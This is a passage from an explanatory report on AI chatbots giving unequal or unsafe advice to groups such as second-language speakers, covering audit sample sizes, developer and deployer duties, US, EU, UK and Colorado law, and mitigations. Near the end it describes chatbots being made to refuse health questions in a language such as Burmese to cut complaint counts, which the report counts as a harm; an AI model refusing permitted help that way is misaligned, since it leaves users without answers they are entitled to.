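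The order matters because someone who has already seen the results could choose whichever harm or tolerated difference makes the chatbot look fair. The fourth step also prevents the common mistake of treating a failure to find a gap as proof that there isn't one. Young and Matthews avoided this in their pain audit by checking whether differences in pain ratings were smaller than a margin of one point. They describe their less precise opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

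Few organizations could carry out every step. A small charity might have to rely on the first five steps and a few dozen follow-up calls. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that organizations deploying these systems disclose information about their users and about personalization, which would let outside researchers do some of the remaining steps.

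### How many conversations would be enough?

Suppose 20% of native speakers' conversations contain unsafe advice, and the service wants to be able to detect a rate of 23% among second-language speakers. If each group had 100,000 conversations a year, this gap would mean 3,000 more unsafe ones. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

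Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real gap, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The service therefore needs about 2,940 conversations from each group, or 5,880 in total. With only 500 from each, it would detect the gap about one time in five. Real tests usually need more than the basic number:

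| Change to the basic test | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|
| None | 2,940 |
| A 90% chance of detecting the gap | 3,940 |
| Five conversations from each user, which tend to be alike | 4,120 |
| Ten comparisons between groups instead of one | 4,990 |
| A judge that misses 20% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones | 6,680 |

*Each row changes one thing. The third assumes a correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same user, and the fourth uses a stricter threshold to allow for the extra comparisons.*

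An imperfect judge's mistakes make the gap look smaller and so harder to detect. In the last row, the judge would flag 24.0% of native speakers' conversations and 26.1% of second-language speakers', so a real gap of three points would look like about two. The problem is worse if the judge makes more mistakes about one group, because even a very large sample wouldn't correct for that.

Showing that the chatbot is safe enough for second-language speakers requires a different calculation. If the true rate is 20% in both groups, the service would need about 2,790 conversations from each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rate three or more percentage points higher for second-language speakers.

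Counterfactual audits need fewer conversations because they compare two versions of the same question. If the judge's verdict differed between the two versions in 9% of pairs, about 780 pairs would be enough to detect a three-percentage-point gap. But such an audit would miss a gap that arose because second-language speakers had more serious illnesses or left out more details.

Some groups will never supply thousands of conversations. A service with 100 conversations in Santali can't measure a three-point gap, but its staff can ask Santali speakers to read them all. If a dangerous mistake occurs in 3% of Santali conversations, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 will contain it.

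## Who has a duty to prevent unequal harm, and what can they do?

Developers, the organizations that deploy chatbots, and regulators all have a duty to prevent unequal harm, because each can prevent harms that the others can't. The law applies mostly to software that hospitals, employers and public offices use to treat people or make decisions about them, and much less to general chatbots that people consult at home. Several measures look promising, but hardly anyone has tested whether they reduce unequal harm to real users.

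### Developers, deployers and regulators

Only the developer can change a model's training text, tokenizer and tuning. The developer may also have enough conversations to notice a mistake that affects one user in a thousand. It therefore has the main duty to test how the model serves different groups, correct the problems it can and warn customers about the others.

Fournier-Tombs and McHardy point out that people who design or commission a health chatbot may see themselves as an institution informing a large population, while the user often experiences a personal consultation, sometimes in place of a doctor's visit. They argue that the user's view should decide which ethical standards apply. The principles of medical ethics would then apply, including fair treatment of each patient. This is convincing when a chatbot gives individual advice, although a company with a billion users can't follow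 up with each of them as a doctor would.

A hospital or benefits office knows things the developer doesn't, such as which languages its clients speak and when its phone line closes. It should test the chatbot on its own users and keep another way for them to get help. Public offices have an especially strong duty because their clients usually can't go elsewhere. The EU AI Act's *Recital 58* describes people who apply for or receive public benefits as typically dependent on them and vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

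Regulators can make companies disclose results they would rather keep private. They can also protect careful companies from rivals that would undercut them, by holding all of them to the same standard. Without a shared standard, a developer that pays for good medical answers in Santali has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

### When nobody intended the disparity

Suppose a hospital's chatbot misses more blood clots in people who learned English as a second language. The developer didn't know how the hospital would use the model, and the hospital assumed the developer had tested it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to the harm that nobody seems responsible for it.

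People can be responsible for harm they didn't intend. A landlord who never has the boiler checked is to blame if it poisons a tenant. By the same reasoning, a developer or hospital is at fault if it could have foreseen a disparity, could reasonably have checked for it and had the power to act. After years of published audits, developers and hospitals can foresee that a chatbot may give worse answers to people who write in a dialect or a second language. They may not be able to foresee a model's odd reaction to one particular name, but if they leave it alone after somebody reports it, they do so by choice.

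Iris Marion Young distinguished blame for past harm from responsibility for changing an unjust system. In her view, everyone who takes part in such a system shares that responsibility, and those with more power have more of it. This explains why a developer should correct medical prejudices it didn't invent. But when responsibility is shared, everyone can wait for somebody else to act, so the law or a contract still has to assign specific tasks.

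### The United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in many health programs, including those that receive federal money. A federal regulation, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals, other providers and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables that measure these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists screening tools and treatment guidance among the tools covered, so the rule probably applies to a hospital's symptom chatbot.

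These duties are easier to apply to formulas than to chatbots. A hospital can easily see that an old kidney equation includes race. A chatbot may have no such variable and still give worse answers to people who write in a dialect. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but it is unclear whether the hospital would have to look for the problem. When someone consults a general chatbot at home, the rule normally doesn't apply, because no hospital or insurer is using the chatbot to care for them.

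The rule also protects fewer people than it did in 2024. A federal court struck down its protections for gender identity in October 2025, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026). In some audits, transgender patients were among the groups whose medical advice changed most clearly.

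Since 2025 the federal government has also been abandoning liability for unequal impact, which US lawyers call "disparate impact". McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) traces this to an executive order of April 2025. That December, the Justice Department changed its regulations implementing Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The Commerce Department followed in April 2026, and HHS and the Department of Education (2026) in July. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS did not ask for public comment and that its change took effect immediately.

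In the Federal Register (2026), the Commerce Department argued that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination and doesn't explicitly let agencies go further. Opponents of disparate-impact liability also say it pushes organizations to consider race in order to equalize results across racial groups. That objection is weaker for many chatbot problems, because a developer can make a model understand a dialect better without treating anyone differently based on race.

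Suppose a university's financial aid chatbot often misunderstands African American English. Before July 2026, the Education Department could have acted based on the chatbot's effect on Black students. Under Title VI, it would now need evidence that the university intended to discriminate, and showing that the university knew about the problem might not be enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination means acting at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

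The new regulations don't repeal any statute. Congress wrote liability for unequal impact into employment law in 1991, so job applicants can still sue on this ground. The HHS change has a less clear effect on Section 1557, which takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI.

Colorado has also narrowed its law. Its 2024 AI act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments, but the state replaced the act before it took effect and dropped both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions made from January 1, 2027, about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. If software materially influences such a decision, the organization must tell the person. If the decision goes against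 the person, the organization must explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act also divides responsibility between developers and deployers when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws. Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to rank rental applicants and it discriminates against Black applicants. If the developer sold the chatbot for this purpose, the court divides liability according to each side's fault. If the landlord used a general chatbot in a way the developer never intended or advertised, the developer isn't liable under the act.

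Colorado's new duties don't apply to a chatbot that only answers questions or makes recommendations, as long as nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids such use. A woman who asks a chatbot at home what salary to request therefore gets no protection from them. Hospitals are exempt from most of the duties. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and the legislature provided $46,190 for enforcement, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. LawFuel reports that a court has put enforcement on hold while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

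### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes duties in advance on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate, for a public authority, whether someone qualifies for essential benefits or services, and systems that classify emergency calls or triage emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and correct them, whether or not anyone intended them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives draft examples of what counts:

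| Use | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that judges how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help | High-risk |
| A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about one person's claim for care benefits | High-risk |
| A chatbot that gives the caseworker facts, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Software that translates applications for public assistance | Exempt |
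| Software that matches people with support services and fills in their applications | Not covered |

*Draft examples from the European Commission.*

The exemption for translation is hard to defend. The Commission argues that translation doesn't decide whether the applicant qualifies. But if the software translates "I can't work" as "I don't work", the caseworker may reject a valid claim, and this could happen only to people who applied in another language.

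None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as some medical devices, have until August 2, 2028. Systems already in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Under strict conditions, the regulation also lets developers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias, but it doesn't require such tests for systems that aren't high-risk.

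It is unsettled whether a general chatbot that people use at home is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's marketing promotes them. This is stricter than Colorado's approach, but the guidelines won't be binding even in their final form.

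The high-risk categories also fit home use badly. The benefits category covers authorities that judge claims, not people who ask a chatbot whether they might qualify. Asking whether chest pain needs an ambulance is closer to emergency triage, but a developer could try to avoid that category by clearly and consistently excluding such use. The Act requires chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with AI, but this doesn't make the answers more equal.

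### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This public sector equality duty also binds private organizations when they carry out public functions. It covers race, sex, disability, age and several other characteristics, but not income. An authority must consider the likely effects on these groups before and while it uses a chatbot, but it doesn't have to achieve equal results.

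The duty can still have practical force. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached the duty by using facial recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't find that the software was biased. It also ruled that the supplier's commercial secrecy didn't excuse the police, because the duty was theirs. The same reasoning should apply to a hospital that buys a symptom chatbot, and an audit like the one in the previous section would be a good way to comply.

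The duty doesn't apply to a company that offers a general chatbot to people at home. But another part of the Equality Act bans indirect discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, even for free. A provider discriminates indirectly, even without intending to, when it applies the same practice to everyone but the practice puts one protected group at a particular disadvantage and the provider can't justify it. As written, this ban comes closer to covering unequal harm from a home chatbot than the American and European AI rules do. No court seems to have applied it to one yet, and a user would have trouble proving that other people got better answers.

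### Training on preferences chosen to reduce bias

Developers can make chatbots less biased with the same kind of preference tuning that makes them helpful. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti applied this to medical questions in which the patient's identity varied (*Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, 2024). They used another model as a teacher to help identify the preferred answers. In their tests, the training significantly reduced biased patterns.

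This is encouraging evidence about unequal treatment in written cases, but it doesn't show that real patients would be safer. A model can also repeat its teacher's mistakes. If training rewards only identical answers, the model may ignore differences that matter, such as pregnancy.

Training a chatbot to treat groups more equally could also make it less accurate for the group it serves better. Suppose a chatbot sends 90% of men and 80% of women with dangerous chest pain to hospital. Training could raise the women's rate to 90% or lower the men's to 80%. Both would close the gap, but the second would endanger men without helping any women. Developers should therefore publish accuracy for each group before and after training, as well as the gap. The same check is useful for other technical fixes, including rewriting a patient's account of their symptoms and adapting safeguards to a user's profile.

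### Designing chatbots with the people affected

*Achieving Health Equity Through Conversational AI* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2024) proposes a ten-stage roadmap for health chatbots: planning, diversity and collaboration, preliminary research, co-production with the people affected, safety measures, preliminary testing, integration into health care, evaluation and auditing, maintenance, and termination. Few plans for chatbots include termination, but people who rely on a chatbot need an alternative when it shuts down.

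The researchers based the roadmap on 17 guidelines and consultations with 33 people, including community members, designers and health professionals. This is good evidence of what those people consider important, but it doesn't show that following the roadmap makes a chatbot fairer. The researchers call for studies of whether it does. The Dutch chatbot that people with cognitive impairments helped to develop still seemed likely to help some users much less than others.

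Co-design has little risk of levelling down, but it takes time, and people without other care may be waiting. It works best when participants can change the plan. X2AI hired Syrians to adapt the dialect of its chatbot, Karim, but that didn't give them a say in whether Karim should act as a friend to refugees.

### A guaranteed route to a human

Colorado's law sets a useful standard for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the decision, and look at the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the software's output. But people have a right to this review only after an adverse decision, so it doesn't help those who didn't apply because a chatbot gave them wrong advice. A public office should therefore let people reach its staff at any point.

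No trial seems to have tested whether a guaranteed handover to a person reduces unequal harm, and any benefit would depend on staffing. If an office made staff approve every answer, people with simple questions would lose a fast service, and those with complicated cases might wait even longer.

A company that offers a general chatbot usually has no clinician or caseworker to refer users to. It can direct them to a public helpline, but this helps people least in places that don't have one.

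### Investment in neglected languages

A better tokenizer can make a language cheaper to serve, as Sarvam's does for Odia, but making a chatbot more accurate in that language probably requires more good text. Canada's chatbot works about equally well in English and French, which both have plenty of text and official support. Developers have little commercial reason to aim for equal quality in Santali, so governments may have to pay for text, expert reviewers and tests.

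This investment needn't make the service worse for anyone else, though it can if the model is small. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) found that adding languages to a model of fixed size at first helped languages with little training text but eventually lowered performance overall. Making the model larger reduced the problem. A clinic that can only run a small model might do better with one built for its patients' languages.

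### Monitoring after release

Drug regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Doctors and patients report suspected problems, and the company and regulator look for patterns. The regulator can then require a warning or withdraw the drug. A similar system for chatbots could detect mistakes that affect small groups. Each report would need to record the model version, because a developer can change a model overnight.

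Voluntary reports would miss many of the harms chatbots cause. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Chatbot users may report even less, because a person who follows bad advice to stay at home may never learn that it was bad. The people least able to recognize a mistake would also be the least likely to report it, so a low number of complaints from a group could mean that its members are not recognizing mistakes.

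Regulators would therefore also need to examine samples of real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that failures happen in private chats that clinicians and regulators can't see, and that companies publish only aggregate analyses without users' demographics. In their own study, participants exported their chat histories, and a program on the participants' computers removed names and email addresses before the upload. A regulator could pay a more representative panel to do the same after each major release, and have clinicians check the conversations for harm to each group.

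The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law will also be able to request documents about these systems. But these rules may not cover the general-purpose chatbots that most people use.

Monitoring that counts only bad answers can lead developers to refuse questions instead of improving their answers. A developer that received many reports of dangerous health advice in Burmese could stop answering health questions in that language. The reports would stop, but Burmese speakers would lose the good answers too. Regulators should therefore track refusals in each language and treat a sudden rise as a possible harm.
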